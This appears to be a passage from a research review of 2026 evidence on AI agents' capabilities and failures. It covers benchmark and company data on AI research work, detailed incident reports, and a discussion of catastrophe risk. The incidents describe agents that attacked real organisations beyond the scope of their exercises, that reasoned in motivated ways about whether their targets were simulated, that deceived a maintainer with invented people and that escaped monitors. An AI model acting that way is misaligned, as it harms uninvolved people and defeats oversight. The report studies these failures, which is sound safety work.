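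bias² + variance/E

The payment agent with e = 0.2 has a squared bias of 0.08 and a variance of 0.32, for a total error of 0.40. Averaging ten runs reduces the error to 0.112, but more runs cannot bring it below 0.08. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern by averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini on GPQA. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same.

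A majority vote can do even better when the agent is choosing between two options. If an agent has a 20% chance of error on a task and its runs are independent, a vote among five runs is wrong only 5.8% of the time. But if it has an 80% chance of error, the same vote is wrong 94.2% of the time, because voting favors whichever answer the agent gives most often. If the agent always fails the same fifth of its tasks and always passes the rest, voting doesn't change the results.

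Averaging is also impractical for many actions because, as Hägele and colleagues note, an agent acting in the world usually can't return to the starting state and try again. An agent can answer a science question 32 times before its owner uses the result, but sending a payment 32 times would transfer the money 32 times.

With a weakness like KataGo's, averaging can hide the problem. Let q be the share of cases that expose the weakness and s the chance of failure in those cases. Failures from this weakness then occur at the rate

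q · s

Suppose one ordinary game in a million leads to a position where a program loses 97% of the time. A test of 10,000 ordinary games would have a 99% chance of missing the problem. But an opponent who can steer every game to such a position will beat the program in 97% of them. The failure rate depends on the opponent's choices, so results against ordinary players don't predict how often the program will lose to an adversary.

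Different systems can also share a weakness, as the overconfident coding models did. If several Go programs all misjudged the same ring of stones, they would agree on the losing move. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that errors tend to be more correlated among larger language models, even when different companies built them.

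## Measurements of real research work: slow feedback and costly experiments

Researchers can easily repeat a test 30 times when each run takes minutes. But a single experiment in AI research may take days on expensive chips, and its result may still be due to chance.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new training method improves a model's score by δ, and that models trained in the same way differ by chance with a standard deviation of σ. If the team trains n models with each method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For the improvement to be twice that standard error, the team needs

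n = 8σ²/δ²

models for each method. An improvement as large as the noise takes 16 training runs in total, and one half as large takes 64. If each run occupies the team's only machine for a day, the smaller improvement takes two months to confirm.

Success can also be hard to define. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and the value of a new research question may not be clear for years. Limits on experimentation therefore matter more in research than in most software work.

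### METR's tests of judgment

The fast-growing time horizons that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026 come mostly from tasks that a program can score, but METR also tested work that needs judgment. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

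The first result doesn't show how far short the models fell, because "not useful" covers both worthless designs and designs that came close. It also doesn't show how many designs by human experts the same staff would have found useful.

Designing an evaluation is hard partly because the designer has to predict what a test will reveal before anyone runs it. Scoring an argument, by contrast, takes minutes and needs no experiment, so slow feedback during the task can't explain why models are weak at it. A lack of clear feedback during training might, since few philosophical arguments have an agreed grade.

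### Choosing experiments when the score is clear

Models do much better when each experiment returns a reliable score. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models design experiments and interpret the results. They keep their eight tasks secret, but published an example that isn't one of the eight. In it, the tested model must choose the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool about ten times as large, to train a small model in nine languages.

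The model under test describes each experiment to a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, which carries it out on a single GPU and reports the score. The model writes no experiment code itself. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours overall. The model's own reasoning doesn't count towards the GPU budget, so the test restricts experiments much more than thinking.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, who worked under the same limits and without AI help in designing experiments. The best expert attempt at each task became the standard for comparison. The main measure is

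compute multiplier = C_expert(s) / C_model(s)

where C(s) is the GPU time needed to reach score s, and s is the final score of whichever run did worse. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. The last column of the table compares how much each improved on a simple starting solution by the end.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final improvement relative to the best expert |
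|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Best expert attempt | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |

Opus 5.5 was therefore 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, which is a lower bar than beating the best of all 24 experts on every task. It also refused one of the eight tasks. On the other hand, picking the best of several human attempts favours lucky ones, while each model's figure averages several runs per task. The interval is wide mainly because results varied between tasks.

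Gains in the final result were smaller than gains in efficiency. Opus 5.5 improved on the starting solution by only 14% more than the best expert did. Since December 2025, the leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months, but their final improvement has doubled about every 15 months.

The experts were still better at telling real improvements from noise. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, which exposes it to the optimizer's curse, where the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it really is.

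More reasoning can partly replace experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results and set conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its compute multiplier was 1.38 times as high as before, and the work cost 53% more. The interval for that ratio, 0.86 to 2.18, is also consistent with no improvement.

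A model that could predict every result wouldn't need to run experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models predict results on 1,173 experiments, giving them each experiment's description and the earlier scores from the same run. The simplest forecast is that the score won't change. Some of that forecast's error is unavoidable because of random variation, and models have eliminated about half of the rest.

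None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. The experts' submissions didn't either, so these tasks may not require or reward invention.

### When no one supplies the score

Differences between the tasks could explain why models did so well in TasteVal and so poorly at designing evaluations for METR. TasteVal supplies the research problem, a reliable measure of progress and a score that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute. A model designing an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring, and gets no feedback on whether people find the design useful until it has finished.

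Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by hiding the scoring method on four of their tasks. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0, and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts hadn't worked with the scoring method hidden, so the lower figures probably understate how the models compare with people. If the multiplier for Opus 5.5 fell by the same proportion as it did for Opus 5.0, it would be about 1.1, close to the best experts' level.

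When no score was given, Opus 5.0 built its own test, often from public data similar to what it expected in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a portion of its training data that it had set aside, and those results often predicted the hidden score poorly. Working without a given score therefore also requires skill at building a test that predicts the hidden score, and the newer model was better at this.

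Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed much more of the structure in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

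The agents handled nearly all the engineering without help. They repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of hours of GPU time. Their main weakness was interpreting the experiments. One agent tested six signals that might reveal when a model's data had changed. When all six failed, it concluded that no useful signal of that kind existed, which a reviewer called "a huge leap".

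The agents also stopped exploring too soon. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, when a quick test of its first idea gave some positive results. Both agents finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent, although they could check their spending at any time.

Fast feedback didn't solve these problems. The agents could ask AI reviewers for comments on their drafts, and these reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later raised. But the reviewers listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Over about 15 rounds of revision, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of changing their approach.

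Opus 4.8 came close to the best experts in TasteVal, so the difference between the two studies isn't due only to an outdated model. The studies also used different standards, since an expert can do well in 40 hours of GPU time without producing a publishable paper. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but they have not yet tested Opus 5.5.

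### Delegated work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Companies can measure agents on the work their researchers need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of delegated tasks of two to four hours without assistance, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

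Slow feedback probably explains only part of that difference, because programmers can often test inference code by running it. The complexity of the existing software may explain more of it. Checking a training run can also have a narrower goal, such as finding out whether the run has stalled.

Agents contribute less to choosing what to research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

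OpenAI sorted agents' work using categories from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than 60 research tasks, from choosing a direction to monitoring hardware. Long Yue (2026), in a Chinese news report on the September figures, writes that planning, such as deciding whether to continue a project, made up only a small share of agents' output. By mid-August, agents in the research division ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Running time doesn't measure useful output, since an agent can spend hours on an experiment that nobody needs.

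Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. The figure includes changes where a programmer gave one useful hint as well as those where a programmer rewrote half the code, so it isn't the rate at which agents failed. It also covers code changes of all kinds, so we can't compare it directly with OpenAI's 46% for delegated research tasks of a particular length.

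### How people's choice of tasks changes the figures

Researchers choose which tasks to give an agent. If they delegate only the tasks they expect it to finish, its success rate will be higher than it would be on a random sample of their work.

The mix of tasks can also change over time. Suppose an agent's success rate stays at 79% on training-run checks and 25% on complex coding tasks. If checks grow from 10% to 40% of the delegated work, its overall success rate rises from 30% to 47% even though the agent hasn't improved. Some of the rise in OpenAI's figures could have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

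The success rate can also fall as agents improve, because researchers may trust them with harder work. An agent that used to finish 70% of easy tasks might now finish 90% of those and 30% of the hard ones. If half its tasks are now hard, its success rate falls to 60% even though it has become more capable. A change in the success rate therefore measures progress only if the mix of tasks stays the same.

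METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that removes this choice. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active work to make the same training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compared two models, it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. A script's running time is quick to measure, so the result may not apply to research with slower feedback.

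To directly measure the effect of choosing which tasks go to agents, a company could draw tasks at random from everything its researchers plan to do and assign some to agents, regardless of who would normally do them.

### Comparing benchmark forecasts with company data

Naam argues that benchmark forecasts overstate what agents can do in real work. To support this, he converted models' scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability into METR-style time horizons and compared these with the length of internal company tasks that agents finish 80% of the time. He also compared the company figures with the original *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

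| Forecast at 80% success | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark estimate for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Benchmark estimate for the leading model on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The leading model's estimated horizon was 26.7 hours, so the ratios in the last row imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The first row is the fairest comparison because the others also include differences between models or between a scenario and reality.

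A 12-minute horizon is consistent with 46% success on tasks of two to four hours because the 12-minute figure is for 80% success. If METR's curve passes through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at about three hours, its slope β is only about 0.6, so success falls slowly as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon would then be a little over two hours.

The gap between the benchmark and internal horizons is also smaller at 50% success than at 80%. Naam's ratio of 33 implies a benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours at 80% success. If the 50% horizon is four times as long, as in the METR figures that Ord cited, the benchmark estimate at 50% is about 26 hours, roughly 12 times the internal horizon.

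Impossible tasks could produce this pattern. Suppose a share c of delegated tasks can't succeed, for example because the agent lacks a password, and the rest follow METR's curve with β = 1. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

p(t) = (1 − c) / (1 + t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon on the possible tasks. With no impossible tasks, the 80% horizon is h/4. If 15% are impossible, it falls to h/16, while the 50% horizon falls only to 0.7h. If 20% are impossible, no task is short enough for 80% success.

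Naam discusses impossible tasks in an addendum on objections to his argument. Someone studying the model's skill should exclude these tasks, but a manager deciding how much work to delegate should count them, because an agent that lacks a password it needs can't finish the job.

Errors in METR's horizons are unlikely to explain the whole gap. A systematic error in human completion times of the size ErnestScribbler considered would change the ratio from 33 to somewhere between about 14 and 76. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise METR's horizons by 28–47% and widen the gap. Company horizons have a similar weakness, because someone has to estimate how long a person would have taken to do the agent's work.

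Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. This is weaker evidence than the size of the gap, because researchers may have delegated harder tasks as the models improved. He considers another objection, that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

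## Incident reports: capable agents acting on a wrong picture of their situation

Success rates don't show what an agent does when it misunderstands where it is or what it is allowed to act on. In 2026, Anthropic and a British government institute published long investigations of agents that took a security exercise onto the real internet and attacked people and companies unconnected to it.

All these exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, a standard test of hacking skill. The tester hides a piece of secret data, the flag, in a made-up computer network, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. Testers usually switch off the safeguards that stop released models from helping with attacks, to measure everything the model can do.

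### Four exercises that reached real systems

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the first three incidents, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) adds a fourth. An outside company, Irregular, had built all the exercises. Anthropic told each model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a route to the internet open. Anthropic also hadn't told the models which systems belonged to the exercise.

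Claude Mythos 5's task was to attack a fictional company. It found a document telling the company's staff to install software that didn't exist, so it planned to publish malicious software under that name on PyPI, a public registry for Python programs, and wait for the company to install it. When it tried to register, it ran into bot protection and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". One step later it wrote that publishing on the real registry would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. It didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' security certificates, though they were genuine. It also took the year on the computers, 2026, as proof that the scene was staged. A model whose training data end earlier may find the present date implausible, which would make this an expired belief like those in the experiments above.

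Mythos 5 never seriously reopened the question. Fifteen real systems installed its software in the hour before PyPI removed it. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security firms that scan new software, but Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors. It used login details leaked by one of these systems to enter that firm's live database.

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without success, it came across a real company with almost the same name. It recognised that the website and its users were real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked the company in four runs, and in the most aggressive one it downloaded users' records and deleted an account.

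The third incident involved an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the internet while looking for it. The model used roughly 50,000 tokens trying to work out whether this internet was real. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public data store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet and that the computers near its target belonged to other contestants. It broke into one of them. About 500 actions later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

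The fourth incident was the earliest, in January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it broke into another organisation's computer and read one person's private information. The model assumed that the computer was part of the exercise, though it never described its surroundings as simulated. Only about 1% of its reasoning passages raised the possibility that the computer wasn't part of the exercise.

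### The same clues, in and out of context

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised its situation. Researchers showed the tool results from the incident one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. It described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

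So Mythos 5 had the skill to read the clues, but the gap between 79% and 1% overstates how badly it used that skill. The copies had to answer the question, while the working model could skip it. The copies also hadn't read Anthropic's statement that there was no internet access, which would give any sensible reader more reason to doubt a single clue.

The rule for updating beliefs shows how much that statement can excuse. Suppose it makes the odds 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each clue is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After one clue the odds are still 99 to 4, so a careful reader would go on calling the internet simulated. After five independent clues, the odds in favour of a real internet are

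(1/99) × 4⁵ ≈ 10.3

or about 91%. A false instruction can explain why a model dismisses one clue. It can't explain why a model dismisses hundreds, unless each of them is nearly worthless. Anthropic argued something close to this in July, when it pointed out that designers fill these exercises with realistic details, so realism alone proves little. By September it considered the evidence of a real network strong.

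The model also became less likely to recognize the risk as it went on. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed itself to publishing the software, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published, around action 1,400, although nothing it had seen in between justified the change.

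The research model showed a smaller gap. Separate copies judged 66% of its clues to be signs of the real internet, while the model itself judged 31% that way. Those figures cover only the stretch in which it was debating the question, which Mythos 5 barely did, so they don't prove that the research model was less biased than Mythos 5.

### Honest error, motivated reasoning or recklessness

These attacks have three plausible explanations. The models may have made an honest mistake because Anthropic had misinformed them. They may have interpreted the evidence in whichever way let them continue, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Or they may have been willing to risk harming strangers to finish a narrow task.

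If a false belief caused an attack, correcting the belief should stop the attack. Anthropic tested this by editing what each model had seen, restarting the model from a chosen point and watching what it did next.

| Model | With evidence that the target was real | With an explicit statement |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | No clear change in its actions | Never published by the original route once a line identified the host as part of the public internet |
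| Opus 4.7 | Accessed the company in 67% of replays, against 69% without the evidence | 23% after a notice forbidding access, 0% after a direct instruction |
| Research model | Stopped in 5.5% of replays with the real company's name, 0% with an invented one | Stopped in every replay when its reasoning opened with a statement that the target was real |

An honest mistake best explains what Opus 4.7 did. It already knew that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference, but a notice about permission did. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised to be there, it said yes 75% of the time. The mistake may have been sincere, but it was also careless. Opus 4.7 questioned its permission in only 1.5% of replays, and when Anthropic asked who had given that permission, it conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted.

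Honest error explains much less of Mythos 5's behavior. When it was about to commit to publishing, it wrote that the target might be real in 11% of replays without extra evidence and 88% with it, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. In one replay, it wrote that the registry looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". This looks like recklessness, but the model wasn't wholly indifferent. An unambiguous line about the public internet stopped it from uploading by that route, although it looked for a simulated way to upload in 22% of those replays.

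The case for motivated reasoning rests on how Mythos 5 answered questions. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told they were private, compared with 13% otherwise. When researchers asked why it was carrying on after admitting some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words gave some hints that it was less certain than it claimed, but Anthropic regards those results as inconclusive.

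Some of this may be momentum, a tendency to continue whatever the model has been doing. Anthropic inserted a reminder in replays that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. A model with this tendency will also tend to produce reasons for continuing, even without a hidden motive.

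In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. By September, it attributed them to biased reasoning and recklessness, and conceded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

The failure probably came at least partly from Anthropic's choice of training, not just from an unavoidable lack of information. Anthropic had made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained one on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. It released the other because its staff found it much more usable, but now thinks that leaving those tasks out was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more of this training averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

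### The model that stopped

The research model's decision to stop may have been luck. When Anthropic later replayed the transcript from the moment the model recognised the company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. In July, before these replays, the decision had been the most encouraging part of the story, and Anthropic wrote that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models responding better.

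How lucky that was depends on whether the chance of stopping is the same in every run, a question that also comes up with failure rates on long tasks. If every stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, half of such runs would end within about 120 actions. If the chance varies from run to run, some runs would stop almost at once and others might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

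A change to the instructions had a much larger effect. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a task that had become impossible without penalty, the model did so within four turns of losing its target in every replay. The early version of Opus 4.6 had also tried to end its task but couldn't. Both results suggest that some of the harm came from giving capable agents no way to end an impossible task.

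### When the internet access was intended

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw similar behaviour in July without the false instruction. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had connected the agents to the internet so they could download tools. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run. Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

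In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told these agents that the internet was out of reach, so a false statement about access can't explain what they did. They could still have mistaken real people for part of the simulation, since the network they were attacking was simulated and Mythos 5 referred to its real targets as "personas". AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also attacked outsiders in some runs where they had everything they needed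 to solve the challenge as intended.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether better information would have prevented the attack. When an agent's context fills up, the agent continues from a summary of its earlier work. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25 samples.

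As with Opus 4.7, a prohibition changed the model's behaviour far more than facts about the target did. The test was imperfect because the edited summary contradicted itself and still described a plan that Mythos 5 was about to carry out. Momentum from that plan could explain some of the attacks, but it can't easily explain the gap between what the model did and what it said, since both came from the same summary.

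Mythos 5's arguments were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so finding it should barely change the odds. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and found that Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they tested.

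They take this one-sidedness as a sign of motivated reasoning, and it probably is. But the maintainer really was a person, and arguments for the true answer are more likely to be valid, so even an unbiased reasoner would make most of its bad arguments for the false one. A cleaner test would repeat the questions with a simulated maintainer. If the model's bad arguments still all favored a simulation, a general habit of assuming simulations would be a good explanation. Anthropic considers this habit possible because many of its training tasks take place in simulated environments.

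The AISI case therefore weakens the view that misinformation was the main cause. Its agents were allowed to use the internet, but they were wrong about what they could do there and to whom.

### How the incidents came to light

None of Anthropic's four incidents triggered an alarm at the time. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its past tests. It searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing.

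That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them, including the one with the January incident, in August while gathering material for an outside review by METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity.

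The wider search found all four again, which is reassuring, but the researchers already knew about them when they designed the search. A reviewing model can also accept an agent's account of what happened without checking it. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning in the transcript led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

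AISI was much quicker. On 28 July, its security staff received an alert about unusual data leaving a test system, and they stopped every run within an hour. But the alert came from general network monitoring, and the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI has since tightened its internet controls and begun to watch tests as they run.

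### Why the cases don't give a failure rate

As the Go programs showed, a system can perform well on average and still fail in unusual conditions. A driverless car could crash far less often than human drivers but go wrong at almost every closed construction zone. These failures would barely affect its average, because few miles of driving pass through such zones.

Nobody knows how often agents faced the conditions that led to these security incidents. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search attacked real organisations, or about one in 23,500, but that total counts every run in which Claude might have reached the internet. A useful rate would divide the attacks by the number of runs in which the agent had an open route to the internet and couldn't reach its assigned target. Anthropic hasn't published that number. It would have to include runs in which an agent noticed the open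 route and left it alone, which incident reports leave out.

AISI's figures look more like a rate, with unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs with Mythos 5. If the runs had been independent, that would put the true rate for that exercise between about 11% and 35%. But they weren't all independent, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found them and reused the accounts it had set up. AISI can't say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

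Researchers can get the missing run totals from simulations, because they decide how many runs to start. Anthropic recreated a challenge with no permitted solution, and Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in Anthropic's simulation | Tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
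| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

In both tests, Mythos 5 did worst of all the models included. The other figures differ between the tests by a factor of 5 to 110. Anthropic counts more kinds of action, such as creating a false identity, and the AI system that ran its simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour. Because the results differ so much for the same models, neither column can serve as an estimate for ordinary work.

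The lower rates for newer models are also hard to interpret. In AISI's simulation, the newer Claude models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 did that their alignment was being tested, which may be why they behaved well. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. In Anthropic's simulation, every run with a severely harmful action included a correct statement by the model that something in its environment was fake. The real incidents matter because the models held the same belief and were wrong, but the incidents are too few and too different from one another to show how often that happens.

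## Expert assessments: do the limits prevent catastrophe or change its form?

None of the security incidents of 2026 became a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control over AI. Experts disagree about how much the agents' own limits explain this. Some think those limits protect people now but are disappearing, while others expect them to last for decades. The limits might also change what kind of disaster is likely. Limited agents might be more likely to cause accidents than to carry out long plans, or more likely to try to gain power before they are able to succeed.

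### Industrial accidents instead of a steady wrong goal

In the classic scenario of misaligned AI, a system with superhuman skill pursues a goal its makers didn't intend, and seizes power as a step towards it. Hägele and colleagues point out that, besides having the wrong goal, the system would have to pursue it coherently for a long time.

A language model starts out predicting text rather than pursuing goals, so developers have to train it both to pursue goals and to pursue the ones people intend. In the classic scenario, training makes the model good at pursuing goals but gives it the wrong one. If the model instead has roughly the right goal but pursues it unreliably, it will sometimes do damage that serves no purpose, like a tired operator who opens the wrong valve at a chemical plant. Hägele and colleagues expect more of these accidental failures, because longer reasoning made the tested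 models' errors less consistent. They conclude that research on badly specified goals, and on models that exploit flaws in how developers score them, becomes relatively more important.

The best objection is that the measure compares separate runs, whereas an agent can do great harm by acting consistently within a single run. Imagine an agent that picks one of ten harmful goals at random at the start of each run and pursues it skilfully to the end. Under the squared-error version of the measure, 45% of its error would count as incoherent, even though each run was coherent. The Mythos 5 run that published malicious software was closer to this than to an accident like turning the wrong valve. Like many industrial accidents, it began with a human mistake, in this case about internet access, but the model then kept to its plan for more than a thousand actions.

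Defenders of the accident view can reply that taking and holding power would require many runs over months, and that agents whose plans differ from run to run wouldn't make cumulative progress. This is a real obstacle, but agents can leave behind resources for later agents to use. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had set up.

Accidents can also do great harm, depending on what the agent can access. A careless agent with control of a power grid, for example, could cause a disaster without having any goal of its own. The accident view is therefore mainly about what causes the harm, and gives little reason to expect less of it.

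### Limits as today's main protection

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment in the company's models is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. It says the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also says that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that, if it existed, safeguards would probably stop much of the harm.

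METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

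It matters which part of the argument carries the weight. A simple way to write the risk is

risk = P(misaligned) × P(able to do it) × P(not stopped)

where each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold. Suppose the three values are 10%, 1% and 50%, so that the risk is 0.05%. If the models' ability rises from 1% to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2.5%. To bring it back down, developers would have to make misalignment and failures to stop it fifty times rarer between them.

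There were already signs in the spring that this protection was incomplete. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that agents in use inside these companies could plausibly have launched a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing, and plausibly had a reason to try. Starting one is much easier than keeping it hidden or using it to take control, so this finding is compatible with a low risk of catastrophe.

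Anthropic acknowledges in its report that relying on limits has a weakness, because models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, relevant capabilities may change suddenly with scale, and models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Evidence of a model's limits is less reliable if the model can hide its capabilities, which is also when that evidence is most needed.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

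In November, METR published its assessment of research at Anthropic, with most of the evidence redacted by the company. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks, and they held about 15 interviews. They judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The public evidence is an internal version of Epoch AI's index of general capability. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these estimates of progress since October 2025:

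| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

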